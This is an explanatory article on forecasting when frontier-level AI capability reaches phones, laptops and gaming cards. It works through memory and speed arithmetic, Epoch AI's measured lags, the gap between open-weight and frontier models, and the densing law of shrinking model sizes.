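# Forecasting when frontier AI capability reaches cheap devices

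## What is being forecast, and what a cheap device can run

Abilities that first appear in the largest AI models often appear later in models small enough to run on hardware an individual can buy. Forecasters try to predict when this will happen. A frontier model is one at or near the highest measured capability on a given date, and it normally runs in a data centre. A cheap device is a phone, an ordinary laptop or a single gaming graphics card. The lag is the time between the first frontier model to reach a given standard and the first model of another class to reach it.

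OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a service on remote servers. Twenty-one months later, in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described running a model of about that standard, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory that he had owned since January 2023. His first attempt used up all the memory and crashed the machine. In March 2023, the best model he could run on the same laptop felt to him like GPT-3, OpenAI's system of 2020. Llama 3.3 scored 49.78 on LiveBench, a public test of language models, and GPT-4 Turbo, the April 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 49.83. The Llama score is for the full-size model, though, and Willison ran a compressed copy that probably does a little worse.

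Several groups would like to know such dates in advance. A buyer choosing between a subscription and a more expensive computer wants to know whether the model they need will fit on that computer while they still own it. A software developer wants to know when an app can do its work on the customer's own phone. Regulators and people who defend against attacks have the most at stake, because once a model runs on private hardware, no outsider can monitor its use or switch it off. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more generally that society needs to become better able to cope with AI systems, in addition to controlling what they can do.

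In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. They might help power grid operators rework their security, or stockpile protective equipment against an outbreak. The buffer grows if something delays wide access or if a clear forecast comes sooner, so forecasting the date of wide access well is part of the defence.

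Toner argues for planning around the buffer, instead of trying to stop the spread for good, because the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. Rules about the frontier can cover a few enormous computing clusters, but rules about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would have to cover smaller and more common machines every year. She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. She also says a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would bring the ability to cheap devices without anyone releasing a new model.

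### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The "70B" in Llama 3.3 70B stands for 70 billion parameters. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. GPT-4's parameters are not public, and Willison did not run GPT-4 itself. The model that reaches a cheap device is nearly always a different one that matches the older model on some measure, so the choice of measure matters a great deal in what follows.

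Developers commonly publish models with each parameter stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model of April 2026, takes up 55.6 GB in that form. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, most often about four, and the quantised copy that Willison ran took 16.8 GB. This lowers the model's quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the usual loss at 1 to 3 points on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index combines many tests, and the best open models that fit a large laptop scored in the mid-forties on it in spring 2026. Published scores nearly always describe the unquantised model, so they slightly overstate how well a quantised copy performs on a laptop.

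Llama 3.3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. The device still has to store all 117 billion, because the next token may need different experts.

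### What a forecast has to fix

The date in a forecast like "GPT-4 on a laptop by the end of 2024" is meaningful only if the forecast specifies the capability level (a stated score on a stated test, or success at a named task), the device (with its memory and price), and the event that counts as arrival.

The research organisation Epoch AI has published a table of scores, running to August 2025, that makes it possible to watch the date move. Take the claim that an open-weight model as good as o1-mini runs on a gaming card. OpenAI released o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI counts a model as runnable if it has at most 28 billion parameters for a 24 GB card, or at most 40 billion for a 32 GB card. Its data then give these dates for the first match:

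| Test | o1-mini's score | 32 GB card | 24 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 74 | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 60 | 22 January 2025 | 19 March 2025 |
| LM Arena (users' votes between answers) | 1,335 | 6 March 2025 | 12 March 2025 |
| Artificial Analysis index (2025 scale) | 43 | 6 March 2025 | 29 April 2025 |

The lag is either a little over four months or seven and a half months, depending on the cell. Even the earliest date needs qualifying for the larger card, because Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 went on sale only at the end of that January.

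The matches in different cells also came from different models. The January matches came from models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The match on users' votes for the 24 GB card came from Google's Gemma 3 27B. People liked its answers about as much as o1-mini's, but it did far worse on the tests, scoring 25 on the composite index against o1-mini's 43. I would call these two different capability levels with the same reference model.

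If the target is harder, there may be no date yet on which a cheap device reached it. The full o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on the same index. An open model from Alibaba with 31 billion parameters, which fits the 32 GB card, reached 53 on 29 July 2025. When Epoch AI's table ended a week later, no model small enough for the 24 GB card had reached 52. On the other three tests, no model that fits either card had matched o1, although the closest was one point short on the science questions (74 against 75), a gap too small to mean much.

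The choice of event can move the forecast date further than either of these. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, July 2026) describes an experimental program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. If the event is the first time a near-frontier model can run at all on an ordinary PC, it had happened by that month. But Colibrì is slow, and whether anyone would use it depends on its speed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* counts a model as usable at 5 tokens per second or more. That is lenient for a reasoning model, because a 20,000-token output takes 67 minutes at that speed, compared with under seven minutes at 50 tokens per second.

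Wide ownership comes later still. Epoch AI puts the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500, and few households will buy one to run a language model. Which event to forecast depends on who needs the forecast. An attacker needs only one working machine, so defenders should forecast the first usable run, or even the first possible one if the attacker can wait overnight for answers. A phone app developer has to wait until most customers own a phone that can hold the model.

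### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model fits on a device comes down to an addition:

memory used = weights + KV cache + overhead

The KV cache (for "keys and values") is a model's working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token in the context, the text the model is currently reading and writing, so the model does not have to recompute them. The cache therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. Overhead is the memory that the software itself uses.

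Epoch AI calculates how much memory 4-bit models need. Each parameter takes an average of 0.54 bytes, which is half a byte for the four bits plus some bookkeeping. Epoch AI also allows 6.6 GiB of cache for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB of overhead. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte, so a card sold as 24 GB has 22.4 GiB and a 32 GB card has 29.8.) A model with 27 billion parameters has 13.6 GiB of weights, so it needs 22.2 GiB in total and just fits on the 24 GB card. On the 32 GB card, the cache and overhead leave 21.2 GiB for weights, enough for about 42 billion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds down to 40 billion.

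Real files tend to be slightly larger than 0.54 bytes per parameter. The quantised Qwen3.6-27B takes 0.62, and the two copies of Llama 3.3 that Willison downloaded, at 42 GB and 37 GB, take 0.60 and 0.53. At 0.60, the ceilings drop to about 25 and 38 billion parameters.

Longer texts need much more memory than that. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and it estimates that the cache takes about 15 GiB at that length. This leaves 5.4 GiB for weights on the 24 GB card, enough for roughly 11 billion parameters, and 12.8 GiB on the 32 GB card, enough for roughly 25 billion. On these assumptions, the 31-billion-parameter model that matched o1 in July 2025 no longer fits on either card at the length of text a reasoning model is likely to need.

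That conclusion is probably too harsh. Epoch AI based its cache estimate on the dimensions of Meta's Llama family and notes that the cache can be shrunk. A newer model gives some idea of how much the calculation may overestimate memory use. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*, reports that Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model of November 2026 with 26.4 billion parameters, occupies about 20 GB, whereas Epoch AI's calculation for 8,000 tokens would give it 23.5 GB. Forecasts that use the calculation should state the context length alongside the model size, because the model size they allow can differ by a factor of two between short questions and long reasoning.

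### How fast a device can write

A model that fits may still be too slow. To produce a token, the device has to read every parameter that the token uses out of memory, and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Generating each token with a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 40 GB from memory. Apple's M4 Max laptop can read 546 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 546 ÷ 40 = 13.7 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 in practice. Willison's older machine ran the 37 GB copy of Llama 3.3 at 8.7 tokens per second.

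gpt-oss-120B is larger than the dense model, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. At 0.54 bytes each, the same M4 Max has to read about 2.8 GB per token, which raises the limit to nearly 200 tokens per second. The actual speed is 40 to 60, so the formula is a much looser guide here than for the dense model. Reading the cache, choosing experts and doing the arithmetic also take time, and they make up a larger share of the total when reading the weights takes so little. On recent MacBooks, speed falls by 30 to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens.

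Mixture-of-experts models can thus run at a usable speed on a device with slow memory, provided it has a lot of memory. A laptop with 128 GB suits them very well, while a gaming card, which has fast memory but little of it, gets more from a dense model that fits entirely in that memory.

Software can partly work around both limits. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that runs a 125-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a PC whose graphics card has only 12 GB of memory. The model has 24,576 small experts and uses ten per token. Strata keeps the most-used experts on the card, the full set in main memory, and a 29 GB lookup table on disk. It also predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. The project claims 50 to 90 tokens per second.

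Colibrì takes the same idea of spreading a model over slower storage to its extreme by reading part of the model from disk. A disk delivers a few gigabytes per second, while a good laptop's memory delivers hundreds, so the model generates text much more slowly.

### What each class of device holds

A model cannot use all of a laptop's memory. Trevor Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory and found that the system made 28 GB available to the model. With other programs open, he sometimes had only 6 to 11 GB free. The laptop ceilings below are rough estimates that apply the same share (28/36) to Epoch AI's sum.

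| Device | Ceiling at 4 bits and 8,000 tokens | Largest model reported to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, 8 to 12 GB | None: the assumed cache and overhead fill it | Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.54 GB file |
| Laptop, 16 GB | 7 to 8 billion parameters | Gemma 4 E4B |
| Graphics card, 32 GB | About 40 billion | Dense models of 33 billion, such as QwQ-32B |
| Laptop, 128 GB | About 180 billion | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion (80.8 GB); GLM-4.6, about 110 GB |

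Epoch AI's assumptions don't hold for the phone row. Small models have much smaller caches, and Willison found Gemma 4 E2B on an iPhone "both fast and genuinely useful". Xataka mentions enthusiasts who already run slimmed-down variants of Inkling 2 Mini on iPhones, but for now that is a "first possible" event at best. Lasn recommends E4B for the 16 GB laptop because it fits alongside everything else on the machine.

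The models in the bottom row exceed its 4-bit ceiling because their publishers compressed most of the weights to about two bits. Larger models are not reliably better there. GLM-4.6 scores 33 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, the same as gpt-oss-120B, whose file is little more than half the size. Qwen3.6-27B scores 46 with a file a seventh the size of GLM-4.6's, and it also fits on the 32 GB card.

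A 128 GB laptop is also hard to call cheap, since Apple sells that much memory only at the top of its range, and memory prices may make it even less affordable. The Strata machine is closer to what people own, with a 12 GB card, 32 GB of main memory and about 80 GB of disk space. The table's method would rule out running a 125-billion-parameter model on that card, but Hackaday's writer got it working after some trouble with compilers, so the table's ceilings are best read as what fits comfortably. The writer found the model decent at spotting faulty code, but it gave confused answers about who had founded Hackaday.

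## Adding the observed lag to the frontier date

The simplest way to date an arrival is an addition:

arrival date = date the first frontier model reached the level + lag

If models that run on gaming cards have usually matched frontier models about nine months later, an ability that appeared in a data centre in June should reach a gaming card the following March.

This method is simple, and it avoids estimating each cause of the lag separately. A forecaster who builds the date up from its parts has to estimate how fast algorithms improve, how much memory next year's cards will have, and whether any developer will publish a suitable model. Each estimate adds error, and the estimates depend on each other because developers tend to choose model sizes that fit the cards people own. The observed lag already reflects the combined effect of these factors, along with any that nobody thought to list.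 The method requires no theory of why small models improve, and anyone with a table of release dates and scores can check it.

The method assumes that the future lag will resemble the past one. It also needs a frontier date to start from. If no model has the ability yet, the forecaster has to forecast that date first, and any error in that forecast carries over into the result.

### Epoch AI's measurement on gaming cards

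Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the most careful measurement of this lag in August 2025. At each date, they compared the best model of any kind with the best open-weight model that fit on the top gaming card. The size limit rose from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the 32 GB card replaced the 24 GB one.

Epoch AI mostly tests frontier models and tends to miss small ones, so Somala and Emberson looked for strong small models in the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in February 2025, and in results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When a model had several scores on the same test, they used Artificial Analysis's score if there was one, then Epoch AI's, then the developer's, which tends to be slightly higher.

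For each of four tests, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the leading frontier models over time and another to those of the leading models that fit on one graphics card. The lag is the average time between the two lines. It was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 on LM Arena. Epoch AI summarises this as 6 to 12 months. The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. An S-shaped curve is a more natural fit than a straight line, because test scores can't go above 100%, but it gave very similar results.

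The study counts only models that fit entirely in the card's memory at 4 bits per parameter. Stronger compression, or moving part of the model to the computer's main memory, would shorten the lag modestly but reduce quality or speed. The true lag is longer for long reasoning, which needs more memory than the size limits allow for. Epoch AI also left out some models that nobody had scored, and it warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use somewhat longer. These factors would change the estimate in different directions, so 6 to 12 months is not obviously too short or too long.

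The gaming-card study is getting old, though. Epoch AI repeated its finding in a round-up of 2025 as "a year or less". *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of work on open models, includes two later estimates for open models of any size but no new edition of the study up to the end of October 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released on 14 April 2026, is small enough for the 32 GB card and scores 145.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The first frontier models above 145.0 were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out on 16 April 2025, so the lag is almost exactly 12 months. The 90% interval on the Qwen score runs from 142.1, which would make the lag 16 months, to 148.1, which would make it 8. One model can't show that the lag has grown since 2025, but this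 result gives no sign that it has shrunk.

Anyone repeating the study would also have to rethink the 40-billion-parameter size limit, because a limit on total parameters would wrongly exclude the newer Qwen4-35B-A3B. Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists that model at 57 billion parameters, but many of them sit in a lookup table that can stay on disk. According to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model at home, the rest takes 20.5 to 24.7 GB at 4 bits, which leaves some room on a 32 GB card.

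### One case: o1

Adding Epoch AI's average lag for each test to o1's release date, 5 December 2024, gives four forecasts, which the study's table of scores can check up to 5 August 2025:

| Test | o1's score | Forecast match | Best card-size score by 5 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 52 | mid-June 2025 | 53 (29 July) |
| MMLU-Pro | 84 | mid-July 2025 | 82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75 | mid-July 2025 | 74 |
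| LM Arena | 1,398 | mid-December 2025 | 1,382 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 passed o1 on the index after 7.8 months, about six weeks later than forecast. When the table ended, the matches on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond were about three weeks overdue, and the LM Arena match was not due yet. That is a decent result, but the test is easy because the average lags come from the same data.

The o1 case also shows how averaging lags by hand can underestimate them. Someone who collected every match in August 2025 and averaged the delays would have included o1's 7.8 months on the index but left out the three cases where it was still unmatched after eight months. Such a list omits the levels that take longest to match, so the average comes out too short. Fitting lines to the best scores, as Epoch AI did, avoids most of this bias.

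The lag for o1 looks longer on the broader ECI. The first card-size model in Epoch AI's table to beat o1's score of 142.7 is the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, more than 14 months after o1. The table has no score for Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, so a card-size model may have beaten o1 earlier.

### From the frontier to open weights

The total lag has two parts. The open-weight lag runs from the first frontier model at a given level to the first open-weight model of any size at that level. The device lag runs from that open-weight model to the first one at that level that fits on a cheap device. It is useful to separate them because they have different causes, and because a forecaster needs only the device lag once an open model has reached the level.

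Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, with an average capability gap of 8 ECI points. In October 2025, it had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

The two 2026 figures, a gap of 8 ECI points and a lag of four months, seem inconsistent at first. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or about seven months. The 90% interval on the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to six to nine months, which excludes the four-month lag.

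Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resamples the underlying benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It uses a generous standard, under which an open model has caught up with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month is small enough that uneven release timing could explain it, because 14 points a year is an average over nearly two years.

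Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how the rule works. It scores 151.0, and the first frontier model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1, released five months earlier on 18 November 2025. But the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap. If Kimi wins 5% of the redraws against Gemini 3 Pro, the count starts instead at the next better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, from 11 December, and the lag drops to 4.3 months. When models have fewer test results, their scores are less certain, so the rule gives a shorter lag for the same models.

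Adding six to seven months to the frontier date therefore gives the better estimate of when an open model will probably have matched the frontier. Adding four months gives a date closer to when one might have matched it, and someone preparing defences may have good reason to plan for that earlier date.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, whose purpose is to compare models across years. For each major open release, he took the day the weights became public and looked back to the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind:

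| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the day of his count, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models with a score of 337. Its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since its weights were released. Amazon Ergo, the best open model from an American company, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so anyone unwilling to run a Chinese model would have waited about three months longer.

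The 64-day lag applies only to a score of exactly 337, the highest that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached. Lags were longer for lower scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 323 on 9 June 2026, and if no other open model matched that before Kimi K3.1 Pro did on 4 November, the lag for that score was 148 days. A forecaster usually starts from a particular frontier model's score and can't know whether the next open release will score just above it or far above it, so the lag for an open model's top score at release is at the short end of what to expect.

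The measured lag depends as much on the choice of index as on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and placed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. On the ECI, the first frontier model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in cyber skills is also six to seven months.

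All these lag estimates start from public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true open-weight lag longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which also suggests that the published lags are too short.

### From open weights to a cheap device

None of the leading models in Raschka's table would fit on a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take about 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits. The device lag is the time until a much smaller model reaches the same level.

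DeepSeek-R1 shows how short that wait can be. It was released in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini. In Epoch AI's table, the distilled DeepSeek model that matched o1-mini on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond follows R1 by two days. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched o1-mini on the Artificial Analysis index six weeks later. A large open model can thus speed up the development of small ones, because developers can train them on its outputs.

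The wait was longer for the level of Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which scores 145.0 on the ECI. The first open model of any size to pass that score in Epoch AI's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, which splits the 12-month total into an open-weight lag of 6.7 months and a device lag of 5.2. This split is uncertain because an Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters had reached 144.8 in July 2025, and the difference is far too small for the index to separate the two levels. If that model counts, the open-weight lag shrinks to 3.3 months and the device lag grows to 8.6, while the total stays at 12 months.

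One reason to expect the device lag to grow is that the leading open models have grown much faster than the cards' capacity to run them. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists 1 trillion for the Kimi models from K2 to K2.6, 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026. Kimi K3 is about seven times the size of Llama 3.1, while the largest model the best gaming card can run went from 28 to 40 billion parameters over the same two years. Llama 3.1 was about 14 times the limit of the best card in 2024, and Kimi K3 is 70 times the limit today. For a model at Kimi K3's level to fit on today's card, the size needed for that level has to halve about 6.1 times, compared with 3.9 times for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

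The same growth could shorten the open-weight lag in counts like Raschka's, because a developer that publishes a larger model gets closer to the frontier. But publishing a larger model does not by itself bring that ability to a laptop, so the 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too short as an estimate of when frontier ability will reach home computers.

Scores from spring 2026 are consistent with this. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best proprietary model scored 60 on the company's Intelligence Index and the best open models scored 54. The strongest small model in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 46. If both sources used the same version of the index, the best open models trailed the best proprietary model by 6 points, and Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a 32 GB card, trailed the best open models by another 8.

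Osman (2026), a practitioner, was even more pessimistic in the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, guessing that a model of GLM-5.2's class would run on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Adding the open-weight lag of 3.4 or 7 months would make the total about two years, at least twice what Epoch AI found in 2025.

The measured dates don't yet prove that the device lag is growing. On the ECI alone, the first card-size model in the table to match o1-mini was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, 6.5 months after R1. That is within the 5.2 to 8.6 month range for the later level. But the table has no scores for QwQ-32B or several other strong small models of early 2025, so the earlier device lag was probably shorter than 6.5 months. The evidence that the lag is growing comes more from the sizes of the models than from the dates.

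### When the two trend lines have different slopes

A constant lag assumes that models on cheap devices improve as fast as the frontier does. Suppose instead that the frontier gains f points a year on some test and the best device-size models gain g. Two levels that the frontier reached a year apart are f points apart, and the small models need f ÷ g years to climb from the lower to the higher. So the lag changes as follows:

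change in lag per year of frontier progress = f ÷ g − 1 years

If small models improve as fast as frontier models (f = g), the lag stays the same. It shrinks if small models improve faster and grows without limit if they improve more slowly.

On LM Arena, where users' votes produce a rating like those in chess, Epoch AI found that the frontier gained 80 points a year and the card-size models gained 125. The formula gives 80 ÷ 125 − 1 = −0.36 years, so the lag should fall by about 4.3 months for each year of frontier progress. Individual models in its table broadly agree:

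| Frontier model | Rating | First match on a gaming card | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4 preview, November 2023 | 1,314 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1,367 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | 9.2 |
| o1, December 2024 | 1,398 | None by August 2025 | More than 8.0 |

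In early August 2025, GPT-5 had the highest rating in the table, 1,461, and the best card-size model was 79 points lower. If the lag stayed at 12.4 months, a card-size model would match GPT-5's rating in August 2026. If card-size models instead gained 125 points a year, they would close the gap in 7.6 months, by March 2026.

A lag of 12.4 months that falls by 4.3 months a year reaches zero in under three years. After that, models on gaming cards would be ahead of the frontier, which is impossible by definition, so at least one of the trend lines has to change slope. The fall also doesn't appear on every measure. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lags for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 were 9.4, 8.3, 5.7 and 7.8 months.

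On the ECI, the lag appears to be growing instead. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 122.4 in June 2024, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 in April 2026, a gain of 12.5 points a year. With the frontier gaining 14 points a year, the lag would grow by 1.4 months a year. Measured from Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 131.0 in December 2024, the gain is only 10.5 points a year, and the lag would grow by four months a year. Each slope is based on two models from a table that is missing many small models, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact values. But they do show that whether the lag grows or shrinks depends on the test.

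Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI score of any frontier model in June 2026. If the 12-month lag measured from o3 stays constant, a model running on a 32 GB card will match it in June 2027. Using the two ECI slopes instead moves the date to late July or late October 2027, and using the ratio of slopes on LM Arena moves it to January 2027. The forecast varies by nine months depending on the assumption about slopes alone.

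A change in the frontier's speed can also change the lag without small models getting any closer. Epoch AI found that the frontier gained 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models arrived and 14 afterwards. A constant gap of 8 points corresponds to 16 months at the old speed and 7 at the new one. Forecasters who see the lag shrink should check whether the gap in points has shrunk too. For open models, Epoch AI's estimate of that gap rose from about 7 points to 8.

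### Phones

No study like Epoch AI's exists for phones, and the evidence is much weaker. The most specific claim is in *Pocket Power*, where the investor Tunguz (2026) says that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, released in April 2026, matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on a phone. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the lag is 23 months. The comparison rests on a few benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval, and Tunguz doesn't say how much memory the phone needs.

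Another candidate in Epoch AI's table is Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025. It has 4.2 billion parameters and would take about 2.3 GB at 4 bits, slightly less than the Gemma model that Willison ran on an iPhone. It scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, which o1-mini had first reached less than 11 months earlier. But it scored only 52 on MMLU-Pro, which frontier models had passed at least 17 months earlier. These lags differ too much for either to be a safe basis for a forecast.

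GPT-4o is the best case for comparing devices, because models of several sizes have matched it. A 32-billion-parameter model small enough for the 32 GB card equalled or beat it on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the Artificial Analysis index after 8.3 months. A DeepSeek model with 8.2 billion parameters, about the most that a 16 GB laptop can hold, did so on the same three tests after 12.5 months. The phone took 23 months, according to Tunguz. He also says laptops match the frontier within three to four months, but he gives no data for that, and here even the gaming card took more than twice as long.

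## Extrapolating how fast the required model shrinks

A second method is to measure how fast the model size needed for a fixed capability level falls, then calculate when a model of that size will fit in the device's memory. This takes into account both the size of the model that reached the level and the device's memory. Adding a past lag to a release date ignores the model's size, and it also ignores the device's memory unless someone has already measured a lag for that device.

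The case for this method is strong. A device can only run a model that fits in its memory, so forecasting model size addresses the actual constraint. The same rate of shrinking applies to every device, including phones, for which there is no good record of lags. The rate can be estimated from dozens of open models with public sizes and scores, while many lag estimates rest on only a few matches. The method also accounts for the growth of frontier models, which a constant lag leaves out. Leading open models have grown much faster than the memory of gaming cards.

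### From a halving time to a date

Suppose a model with N₀ parameters reaches some level today, and the size needed for that level halves every d months. After t months, the size needed is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/d)

The model fits once N(t) has fallen to M, the largest size the device can hold. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

wait = d × log₂(N₀ ÷ M)

The logarithm is the number of times the size has to halve. Going from one trillion parameters to 40 billion, the ceiling for a 32 GB card, is a 25-fold reduction, or 4.64 halvings. That takes 16 months if the size halves every 3.5 months, 28 months if it halves every six, and 56 months if it halves once a year. Other sizes and devices work the same way:

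| Starting size and device | Halvings | Wait if d = 3.5 months | d = 6 | d = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion, 128 GB laptop (180 billion) | 2.5 | 9 months | 15 | 30 |
| 1 trillion, 32 GB card (40 billion) | 4.6 | 16 | 28 | 56 |
| 1 trillion, 16 GB laptop (8 billion) | 7.0 | 24 | 42 | 84 |
| 2.8 trillion, 32 GB card (40 billion) | 6.1 | 21 | 37 | 74 |

A factor-of-two error in the starting size moves the forecast date by one halving time, while the same error in the halving time, d, doubles or halves the whole wait. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from d.

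The bottom row describes Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. The device lags measured earlier, 5.2 to 8.6 months, would put an equally capable model on a 32 GB card between December 2026 and spring 2027. Even at the fastest of the three rates, the formula gives spring 2028, more than a year later.

Devices improve too. If M doubles every m months, the wait becomes log₂(N₀ ÷ M) ÷ (1/d + 1/m). For gaming cards this has made little difference so far. The step from 24 GB to 32 GB raised M from 28 to 40 billion parameters, which shortens the wait by about half of d, or less than two months if d is 3.5 months and about six months if d is 12.

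The formula also assumes that N₀ was the smallest size that could have reached the level at the time. The first model to reach it is often bigger than necessary, because its developer was trying to set a record and had no reason to save memory. If the best methods of the day could have reached the same level with a model half the size, the wait is one halving time shorter than the formula gives.

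### The densing law

The halving time of 3.5 months comes from work on what its authors call the densing law. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined the capability density of a model as a ratio:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. When the highest available density doubles, a model half the size can reach the same score, so density's doubling time equals the halving time d.

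Finding the reference size takes two steps, because very small reference models mostly score no better than guessing on the tests. Xiao and colleagues first trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of text, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss on the test questions from its size and the amount of training text. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. They next used larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts test score from loss. They can then use the two curves in reverse to convert any model's score into a loss, and that loss into a reference size.

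They applied this to 29 open base models (models not yet tuned for conversation), using scores from five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A straight line fitted to the highest densities on a logarithmic scale gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, that version covers 51 open models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

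One of the preprint's examples compares two models directly, without a reference curve. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B, released just over four months earlier, with about 35% of the parameters. That is 1.5 halvings, or a halving time of about 2.8 months. This supports a halving time of a few months for small models of that period.

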